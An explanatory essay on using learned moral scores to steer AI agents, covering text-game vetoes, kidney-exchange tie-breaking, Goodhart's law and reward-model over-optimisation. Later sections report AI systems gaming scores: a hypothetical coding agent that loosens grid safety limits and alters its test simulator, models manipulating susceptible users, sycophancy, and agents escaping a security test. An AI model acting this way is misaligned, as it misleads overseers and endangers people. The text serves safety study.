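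If A and B were the only options, the minority couldn't block A, because B is only half of the list. The sixty could block B if they all found it unacceptable, because a group of that size only has to prefer more than 40% of the list to the option it blocks. How well the procedure protects a minority therefore depends on the range of alternatives. The procedure can also leave several options unblocked, or none, so a machine using it would still need another way to decide what to do.

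## Using the score to choose actions

A machine needs more than a score to choose an action. The phone has to predict what each alarm setting could lead to and how likely each result is. It also needs a time horizon, since an early alarm looks bad if the prediction stops after ten minutes but may look good if it continues until the owner reaches her desk. And because the model takes text as input, something has to turn each predicted result into a sentence.

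### How rewording an outcome can change the decision

Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to waking early and arriving on time, 5 to sleeping on and arriving on time, and −2 to "I missed the start of the meeting". If the chance of slow traffic is 0.6, letting the owner sleep has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8. This is less than 1, so the phone wakes her. But the late arrival could also be described as "I caught most of the meeting". If this wording scores 1.9 higher, which was the gap between the half-full and half-empty cups, the expected utility of letting her sleep rises to 1.94 and the phone doesn't wake her.

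| | "I missed the start of the meeting" | "I caught most of the meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for arriving late | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Expected utility of letting her sleep | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Expected utility of waking her | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision | Wake her | Let her sleep |

Rewording an outcome changes an action's expected utility by the change in the outcome's score times its probability. The expected utility of waking her was only 0.2 higher than that of letting her sleep, so raising the score for arriving late by about 0.33 would close the gap. Even with the original wording, a slightly different traffic forecast would change the choice, because the phone lets her sleep if it estimates the chance of slow traffic at less than 57%.

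Averaging the scores of several wordings would make the decision steadier, but someone would still have to choose the wordings. The calculation also treats the gaps between scores as amounts of pleasantness, but Bradley–Terry gaps don't measure that.

### Three roles for a score

In this example, the phone maximises the score. A designer could instead give the phone a separate goal, such as getting the owner to work on time, and use the score to set a penalty for each action that serves that goal. A penalty large enough to rule out an action works as a veto. The score can also be used only to break ties between actions that serve the goal equally well.

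The table compares the three roles when the model makes a mistake. The veto rules out any action that scores below 0.

| | Chance of arriving on time | Correct score | Model overrates sleep | Model underrates the wristband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wristband | 95% | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Let her sleep | 40% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| **Choice when maximising the score** | | Wristband | Sleep | Sleep |
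| **Choice with a veto** | | Alarm or wristband | Alarm or wristband | Alarm |
| **Choice with a tie-breaker** | | Wristband | Wristband | Alarm |

When the phone maximises the score, either mistake cuts the owner's chance of arriving on time from 95% to 40%. When it uses the score as a veto or a tie-breaker, her chance stays at 95%, because a high score can't promote an action that the goal ranks low. At worst, an alarm wakes her when the wristband would have been nicer.

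A score with less influence also gives less protection. For example, the phone might have another option, a siren that gets her to work on time 99% of the time but is so unpleasant that its correct score is −6. If the model wrongly gives the siren 0.5, a phone that maximises the score still picks the wristband. A phone that uses the score only as a veto picks the siren, because the wrong score lets it through and it serves the goal best. A phone that uses the score only to break ties picks the siren even if the model scores it correctly, because no other option serves the goal equally well.

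A veto can also cause harm by blocking something useful, such as breaking a window to reach someone trapped in a fire. The harm from a wrong veto depends on how much worse the next-best action is. When a machine picks the highest-scoring of thousands of options, a single badly overrated one is enough to make it choose badly.

### A veto in text adventures

Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether a moral score can restrain a game-playing agent. In these games, made by the 1980s company Infocom, the player reads descriptions of a scene and types commands. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) describes how students learned the games' programming language and spent six months marking the morally significant events in more than 400,000 lines of source code. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects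 the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An act counts as bad if it has a bad side, even when something else might justify it.

The games' own points are a poor moral guide. In expert solutions to the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard.

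The agent, CALM, learns by trial and error. A small language model, GPT-2, generates possible commands, and a second network estimates each command's Q-value, which is the expected total future reward if the agent uses that command now. After each move, training moves the Q-value slightly towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new position. This method, Q-learning, lets the agent account for later consequences without listing every outcome and its probability, but only for consequences that affect game points.

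To add a moral veto, Hendrycks and colleagues changed the Q-values:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the situation, a is the action and f(a) is a classifier's estimate of how immoral the action is. The bracketed term equals 1 if that estimate exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the commonsense morality part of ETHICS. The researchers set τ at 0.39, the level at which the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions in a calibration set.

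The penalty γ was 10 in every experiment. CALM picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so subtracting 10 from an action's Q makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, which in practice bans it. If the classifier flags every suggested command, the penalties cancel out and the agent chooses as it would have without them.

The classifier's only input is the word "I" followed by the command. The input doesn't include the situation or the result, so "I open the door" gets the same score whether there is a garden or a tiger behind the door.

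The researchers started the agents at five different points in each game and let them take up to 100 actions per run. The harm score below is the total severity of everything bad that an agent did to others.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of the available points | Harm per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM, no veto | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM, commonsense morality veto | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
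| CALM, pleasantness veto | 2.44 | 3.96% | 0.62 |
| CALM, veto using the games' true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The commonsense morality veto cut the average harm score by 39% with almost no loss of points. (The paper's text gives this figure as 64%, which doesn't match its own averages.) Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average reduction.

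These results are weak evidence that moral restraint has little effect on an agent's score. All the agents earned less than 4% of the points, so they rarely reached the parts of a game where a veto might block the only way forward. The human experts finished every game and did more harm in total, but much less per point than CALM.

When the veto used the true moral labels instead of the classifier's predictions, the same formula reduced the harm score to 0.13. The remaining harm came from situations the agent couldn't avoid. The formula therefore worked well, at least this early in the games, and the main weakness was the classifier's moral judgement.

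Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting γ times the classifier's probability instead of using a threshold. The penalties for two actions with probabilities of 10% and 30% would then differ by 2 points, even if both actions were harmless. This version did worse than the threshold on both measures, with a harm score of 2.42 and 3.08% of the points.

Another version subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward during training whenever the classifier labelled an action immoral. The harm score was 2.15 with the classifier's labels and 1.26 with the true labels. The size of the penalty may explain part of the difference from the veto, since a large enough game reward can outweigh 0.5. One advantage of penalising rewards is that the penalty can be applied after the consequences of the action are known.

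### Pleasantness as a veto

For the pleasantness veto, the researchers replaced the commonsense morality model with a RoBERTa-large trained on the utilitarianism pairs. The agent avoided any action that scored below −1.92, a threshold that again wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions. Harm fell by 22%, compared with 39% with the commonsense morality model.

The commonsense morality model also did better when the researchers tested the two models without an agent. They generated 100 possible commands at each step of the expert solutions and checked how well each model separated the immoral ones from the rest. Given a random immoral command and a random other command, the commonsense morality model ranked the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time. The pleasantness model did so 59.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

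The training question probably explains much of the gap, since stealing a jewel may be pleasant for the thief. The model would be more useful against acts that people find horrible to commit. There is some evidence for this in the most serious category of harm, which includes killing, rape and torture. This harm averaged 0.040 with the pleasantness veto and 0.054 with the commonsense morality veto. Such acts were rare with either model, so the difference could easily be noise.

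The agent with the pleasantness veto also earned slightly more points than CALM without a veto. Nearly all of that gain came from one game, *Zork III*, so it is weak evidence that pleasantness helps an agent play.

In this experiment, the agent used the pleasantness score only to rule out actions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such a score could in principle also be used to encourage good actions, but they didn't test this use.

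### Reward and harm in later tests

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, also uses text games, but the agent chooses from a menu of ethical and unethical actions instead of typing commands, and it earns rewards for reaching goals. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, agents trained on reward without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between ethical behaviour and success. These results are less encouraging than those from Jiminy Cricket, where the veto barely reduced the agent's success.

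Later work has returned to correcting an agent from outside. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes classifiers that take a MACHIAVELLI scene and the available choices as input, then predict whether each choice involves seeking power, lowering people's well-being or violating an ethical rule. These predictions adjust a trained agent's action probabilities, so the agent needs no retraining. Unlike the Jiminy Cricket classifier, these classifiers use the situation as well as the action.

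The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average and caught 89.6% of the cases they were meant to detect. That is much better than the 2021 models, but errors add up over a long game. If an agent meets ten harmful options and the classifier's errors are independent, the classifier will miss at least one about two times in three.

*MoralityGym*, a set of 98 variations on the trolley problem by Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), removes the classifier's errors. A robot moves around a small grid and has to reach a goal square while one or more trolleys run along tracks. It earns a reward of 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each step and 100 if it gets hurt. This reward doesn't account for people on the tracks, who are covered by a separate moral cost based on a ranked list of norms that the researchers wrote.

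In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the robot does nothing. The robot can flip a switch to send the trolley towards three people instead, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander but saves the five. One norm is to avoid personally causing harm by pushing someone, and another is to minimise deaths. The robot gets a mark between 0 and 1 for each norm, and the higher-ranked norm counts 200 times as much as the lower one.

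| Action | Deaths | Overall mark if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Overall mark if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights make the higher-ranked norm behave almost like a right that no number of lives can outweigh. They also make the marks hard to interpret. When avoiding personal harm ranks first, saving two lives by flipping the switch raises the overall mark by only 0.002, so the average mark can be close to 1 even when many people die.

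Rosen and colleagues published results for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. Agents trained on the reward alone did worse than random choice in 12 of them. Subtracting the moral cost from the reward gave the best result in all 14. In the standard trolley problem with minimising harm to humans ranked first, this raised the mark from 0.037 to 0.935.

PPO-Lagrangian, a well-known method for keeping an agent's cost below a limit, beat training on the reward alone in only four of the 14 cases. So even a correct moral cost may achieve little if the training method handles it badly. Random choice scored 0.955 in one scenario, so a high score there does not show that an agent has learned to weigh anything. Random choice presumably did well because an agent that moves about at random seldom pushes anyone at the wrong moment.

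The agents that did best had trained on a cost function built from the same norms used to evaluate them. *MoralityGym* therefore tests whether an agent can follow a moral score it is given, not whether the score is right. An agent with a learned score might fail to follow it, and the score itself might also be wrong.

### A learned score in a driving test

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a learned score to choose actions. It describes a program that would take over from a self-driving car's normal software when braking can't prevent a collision. The program can keep the car on course or make it swerve left or right.

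The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. The study involved no real or simulated driving, although the numbers match what the driving simulator CARLA could supply.

Two people with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Their answers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, as with the ETHICS pairs. The program then learned to maximise a weighted sum of two rewards:

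R = 0.3 × R(safety rules) + 0.7 × R(learned from raters)

The researchers compared the program's choices with a "utilitarian" answer, the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The program matched this answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the raters' judgements and trained the program on a hand-written reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training.

During training with the raters' judgements, the learned reward levelled off while the true utility, measured by the researchers' own standard, kept falling. People worry that this will happen when a machine maximises a proxy, and the next section explains why it does.

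Mbrice and colleagues think that the raters rewarded apparent heroism. In about half of the scenarios, the program chose to sacrifice the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties, and the raters had responded well to such choices. The researchers also see signs of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. In their view, the program learned ethics as people practise it, which differs from what utilitarianism prescribes.

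The raters may well have preferred self-sacrifice, since nobody asked them to minimise casualties. The "utilitarian" answer is also narrower than its name suggests, because it counts pedestrians but not the people in the car.

But the results don't establish that the program learned the raters' values faithfully. Swerving left was the correct answer in half the scenarios, and the program never chose it. Its 42.5% accuracy is worse than it would have achieved by ignoring the scenario and always swerving left. A preference for heroism doesn't explain why it would swerve right but not left, and omission bias would favour staying on course over swerving either way. Perhaps the reward model had too few judgements to learn from. The researchers attribute the gap between learned reward and true utility to overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with their claim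 that the raters taught the program a coherent objective.

The study's small scale adds to the doubt, since with 40 test scenarios the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. The 90.3% is a peak from a training curve, so it isn't directly comparable with the test result. Mbrice and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters from one college population can't represent people in general. The study is best read as an example of a learned reward diverging from the intended goal, though the cause is not yet known.

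### Breaking ties between kidney matches

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors. If patient A's donor suits patient B and B's donor suits A, both can have a transplant. A computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often several sets are equally large. For example, A might be able to swap with either B or C but not both. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public judgements to choose between sets of the same size.

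The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and whether they had skin cancer in remission. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gave each type of patient a score. For the scores shown here, the chance that one patient is preferred to another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

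| Patient | Learned score | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.994 |
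| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The program first finds the largest number of transplants possible, ignoring the scores. It then looks for the set with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between sets of equal size because their survey had not asked people to weigh different numbers of patients against each other.

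The limit matters because, without it, a program maximising the total score would favour one patient from the top row over four from the second row (1.000 against 0.944), or over more than 300 from the bottom row. Nobody in the survey had endorsed such trade-offs. The score of 1.000 means only that people nearly always preferred that patient when they had to choose between two.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used, but the scores considerably changed which patients did. With the scores, patients of the most preferred type were almost twice as likely to get a match as those of the least preferred type. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O. These patients have few chances of a transplant, so losing a tie can leave them without a kidney.

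The researchers then replaced the learned scores with the alternative weights in the table, which keep the order but make the gaps tiny and equal. The results hardly changed, which is reassuring because the gaps are the least trustworthy part of a Bradley–Terry score. The gaps could still matter in particular cases, such as a choice between one pair of patients ranked top and bottom and another pair ranked second and third. The first pair has the higher total under the learned scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second pair has the higher total under the alternative weights (1.997 against 1.993).

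A single set of scores also gives the same type of patient priority in every tie, even though the people surveyed often disagreed. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) fitted a range of possible weights to the same answers. When a new patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this range to rank the people who might receive that donor's kidney. It still considers only the largest possible sets of swaps, so the weights drawn affect who receives a kidney but not how many people do.

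Freedman measured success by the position of each recipient's type in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 for the most preferred to 8 for the least. The typical average was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 when every patient counted equally. The comparison favours the varying weights because that program maximises scores from the same rankings that the measure uses, while the other two don't use those rankings.

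## What happens when a system maximises the score

In the kidney exchange, the learned score only broke ties between equally large sets of transplants. A maximiser has no such limit. It scores every option it can find and picks the one with the highest score, so a single badly overrated option can determine its choice.

Tests on sampled scenarios are unlikely to reveal this problem, because they weight every scenario equally, while a maximiser acts only on the one with the highest score. Suppose a model scores 999 plans in every thousand correctly and overrates the other one so much that it outscores any correctly scored plan. A test on a hundred pairs of plans would probably find nothing wrong. But a phone that picks the highest-scoring of a thousand plans has a 63% chance of choosing an overrated one, and with 5,000 plans the chance is over 99%.

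The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote him and describe over-optimisation as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

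A pleasantness score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Proxy gaming means raising a proxy without improving what it stands for, or even while making that worse. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that counts publications to measure research success. At first the count and the research improve together, but eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

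### When half of the score is noise

In the simplest case, each option has a true value V and the model's score is S = V + N, where N is an error unrelated to V. Let V and N both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If we know only the total S, we have no reason to credit more of it to one part than to the other, so on average each accounts for half:

E(V given S) = S / 2

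An option that scores 5 therefore has an expected true value of 2.5. If the error had a different variance, the expected true value would be the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)).

This model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, about as many as BERT-large did on the normal ETHICS test. Maximising its score is still worthwhile because, although the score overstates the true value of the machine's choice, that value keeps rising as the machine searches more options.

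Now suppose that the score is exactly right for 999 options in a thousand and off by at least 10 for the rest. Half of these errors exceed 20, a quarter exceed 40, an eighth exceed 80, and so on. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The model now ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly.

| Options compared | Best true value available | True value chosen, ordinary noise | True value chosen, rare huge errors |
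|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 10,000 options, the more accurate model does no better than picking at random. A score of 50 almost never comes from a true value of 50, so the option with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and its score is almost no guide to its value. Under ordinary noise, however, very large errors are as rare as very large values, and the highest score usually comes partly from error and partly from value.

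In both cases the errors are unrelated to how good the options are, so the expected result is at worst average. If the overrated options also tend to be bad, the expected result can be worse than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation plausibly leads by default to a "strong Goodhart regime", in which the developer's utility falls as the proxy rises. Several theoretical results describe when that can happen.

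### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy for the person's utility includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

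They first proved that if the robot maximises the proxy and settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level there. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score. If the phone scores only the owner's morning, it would sacrifice all of her partner's sleep, a missing attribute, for even a slightly more pleasant morning.

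The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, so the best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 for revenue and engagement and 6 for the other two, a total of 18. Maximising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement can raise the total at first, because some resources are unused. If no attribute can fall below 0, the site ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1.

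Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. For any level of utility u, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. When the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level you name, provided some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

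Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In the example, the world has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0.

| Starting point | Utility at the start | Utility after maximising happiness |
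|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

The compactness condition holds in both rows, but only the first starting point leads to a loss. From the second, beauty can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. We therefore can't use the condition to tell whether maximising this proxy will do harm.

The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y with σ(x + y), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking of states doesn't change, and maximising the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but the condition fails because utility can no longer fall below 0.

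Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and that every feasible state that minimises this feature is worse than today's. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy always ends in a state worse than today's. It holds in the first row of the table but not in the second. It depends only on the order of states, which suits a field where raters supply rankings. Like the original theorem, it describes where maximisation ends but not how soon the harm begins.

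### Scores that are right almost everywhere

A score can include everything that matters and still be wrong about a few states of the world. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how rare such errors must be before the worst outcome is impossible. In their simplest model, f(x) is the value that people place on state x, g(x) is the machine's score for it, and both lie between 0 and 1. A number k measures the machine's power to steer the world towards high scores. One kind of optimiser that fits their definition makes the probability of x equal to

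p(x) e^(k g(x)) / Σ p(y) e^(k g(y))

where p(x) is its probability before the machine acts and the sum runs over all states y. When k is 0 nothing changes, and as k grows, the highest-scoring states take nearly all the probability. They define a score g as catastrophic for f if, as k grows without limit, the expected human value falls to that of the worst state. It is η-catastrophic if the expected human value ends at or below some level η. Both definitions must hold for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities.

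One example is a machine that controls two railway switches. If both trains go straight, nothing goes wrong. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

| State | Human value | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The score is correct for three of the four states, but a maximiser still chooses the crash. If all four states start out equally likely, the formula gives the crash a probability of 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and over 99% when k is 50. A weak optimiser's behaviour would therefore give little indication of what a strong one will do.

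Cross and colleagues proved that, if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic score can pass the accuracy test whenever the test allows an error on even one state. Ten switches, for example, have 1,024 possible states. A score that wrongly ranked the worst state first but was otherwise correct would order 99.8% of pairs correctly, yet a system maximising it would choose the worst state.

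The result is milder when people consider several states perfect, because a catastrophic score must then underrate all of them and overrate the worst state. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and people give the states at least three different values, such a score must be wrong about at least 101 states.

For a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues tested how often a score differs from human value by more than a set tolerance. However strict the test, some score passes it and still leads to catastrophe when maximised. They build such a score by adding a thin spike to the true values at the worst state. The spike covers so little of the world that random samples almost always miss it, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

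Their third model covers a score that depends on the right attributes but trades them off differently from the way people do. Suppose people value 2a + b while the machine maximises a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 5 and neither can be negative, the machine chooses b = 5, which people value at 5 when they could have had 10. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 25 instead, the machine's choice still gives people 80% of the best value. The harm depends on which combinations are possible. Cross and colleagues show that maximising a score of this kind can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including one that people like very little. A restaurant machine whose score includes both meals served and customer satisfaction could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

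### From worst cases to trained models

These theorems prove that disastrous scores exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point out that the thin spike isn't a particularly natural function, and they expect the most natural scores that pass a strict test to match human values well. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make such spikes rare. But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, so this tendency alone doesn't determine how likely a spike is. The theorems do show that accuracy on samples, however high, is not enough to establish that a maximiser is safe.

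Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and estimate how much information a safe proxy must contain. They compare two ignorant machines. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward rearranges the world in ways that nobody would want. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below a threshold between these two. They show that, to stay above it, a very capable machine needs a proxy that contains at least this much information about what people want:

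bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable machine could bring about any one outcome. D compares the safety threshold with the result of maximising a random reward, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

If the threshold is 0.5, a random reward yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The rankings of the 13,738 training pairs in ETHICS carry at most one bit each, so they would fall short by a factor of about 170. A pretrained language model also contains information about people's preferences from its training text, and 2.3 million bits would fit in a small image file. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes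 because most will be out of reach.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption does not fit learned scores well, because they work only when judgements carry over from one scenario to the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, so that the value of one member gives the value of all. They argue that this hardly helps, because if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

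That is doubtful for broad groups, though it may be true of small ones. "Nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable machine could nearly always bring about at least one of them, so p for that group would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. Whether the theorem applies to a trained score therefore depends on how broadly the score's judgements generalise and on whether they stay correct in the strange situations that a maximiser might seek out. Answering either question requires experiments.

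### Three routes to a high score

A machine can score highly in several ways without doing what people want. One is to find inputs that the model misjudges, such as a strange plan for the morning that the phone's model overrates. The designer can correct this with a more accurate model.

The second is to change how outcomes are described or shown to the people or programs that judge them, so that even a judge with the right standard may apply it to false information. The phone could report "I caught most of the meeting", or show raters only the good part of the morning. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid that must pass simulated tests and keep power cuts rare. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces the number of cuts, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

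The third route is to change the people whose reactions are scored. A phone that learned from the owner's daily ratings might make her expect so little of her mornings that she rates all of them highly. Her ratings would be sincere, and a model that predicted them perfectly would still reward the phone for lowering her expectations. (A machine that supplied pleasant illusions would raise a related problem, which belongs to the later discussion of the experience machine.)

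### Reward-model over-optimisation

The best-known experiments on the first route are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023; first released in 2022). Measuring over-optimisation with real people would have required new judgements at every stage, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then trained a language model to get high scores from the second one. They could check at any point how the gold model would score the language model's outputs.

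They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the maximiser in the noise example. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far each method had shifted the answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely different answers are before and after optimisation.

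The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula, quoted here from a later paper:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gold score R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero, and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, R peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, then drops to 0.98 at d = 5 and to 0 at d = 7.4.

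Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. However, the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller models.

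The experiment measures the gap between two reward models rather than between a reward model and people, so the peak for real raters could come earlier or later if they would penalise different things than the gold model does. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, which teaches how to train language models from human feedback, describes a similar pattern in practice. The training reward keeps climbing, but scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. The answers become long and confident without being more helpful, or they repeat rare words that happen to score well.

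Some newer methods fit a language model to comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether this avoids over-optimisation. It used GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better in place of the gold score, and found that the same formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The 2026 driving study showed a similar divergence between a learned reward and the researchers' own standard, though on very little data.

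### When users supply the score

User ratings make the other two routes possible because the system talks to the people who rate it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warned that proxies based on human approval are vulnerable to deception.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in ChatGPT because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People often like agreement, so a model can earn good ratings without becoming more useful. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

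Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effect more directly in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving normally with everyone else, even when only about 2% of users were susceptible. An evaluation of average behaviour could easily miss this. Simulated users may be more gullible than real ones, or gullible in different ways, so the study shows that training can produce such targeting but not how common it is in practice.

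Neth sees sycophancy and deception in chatbots as proxy failures, because users reward responses they like. Systems can also focus on the scoring itself. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had broken out of a security test seemed mainly concerned with how the test's scorer worked.

### Finding and correcting the errors

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that the model overrates, ask people to judge them and train the model on the corrections. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues that learned proxies need this kind of robustness because optimisers act like adversaries. The hard test set of ETHICS was also built by selecting pairs on which small models went wrong, but those pairs came from scenarios that workers had already written, whereas an optimiser can try scenarios that no worker would think of.

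How much adversarial training helps depends on how many plans the machine then compares. If training reduces the rate of huge errors from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a machine that compares a thousand plans has about a 10% chance of encountering such an error, down from 63%. If it compares ten thousand plans, the chance is 63% again. Marklund and colleagues say that designers can usually patch a reward against any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Each correction also takes human effort, and the raters have to judge strange cases correctly.

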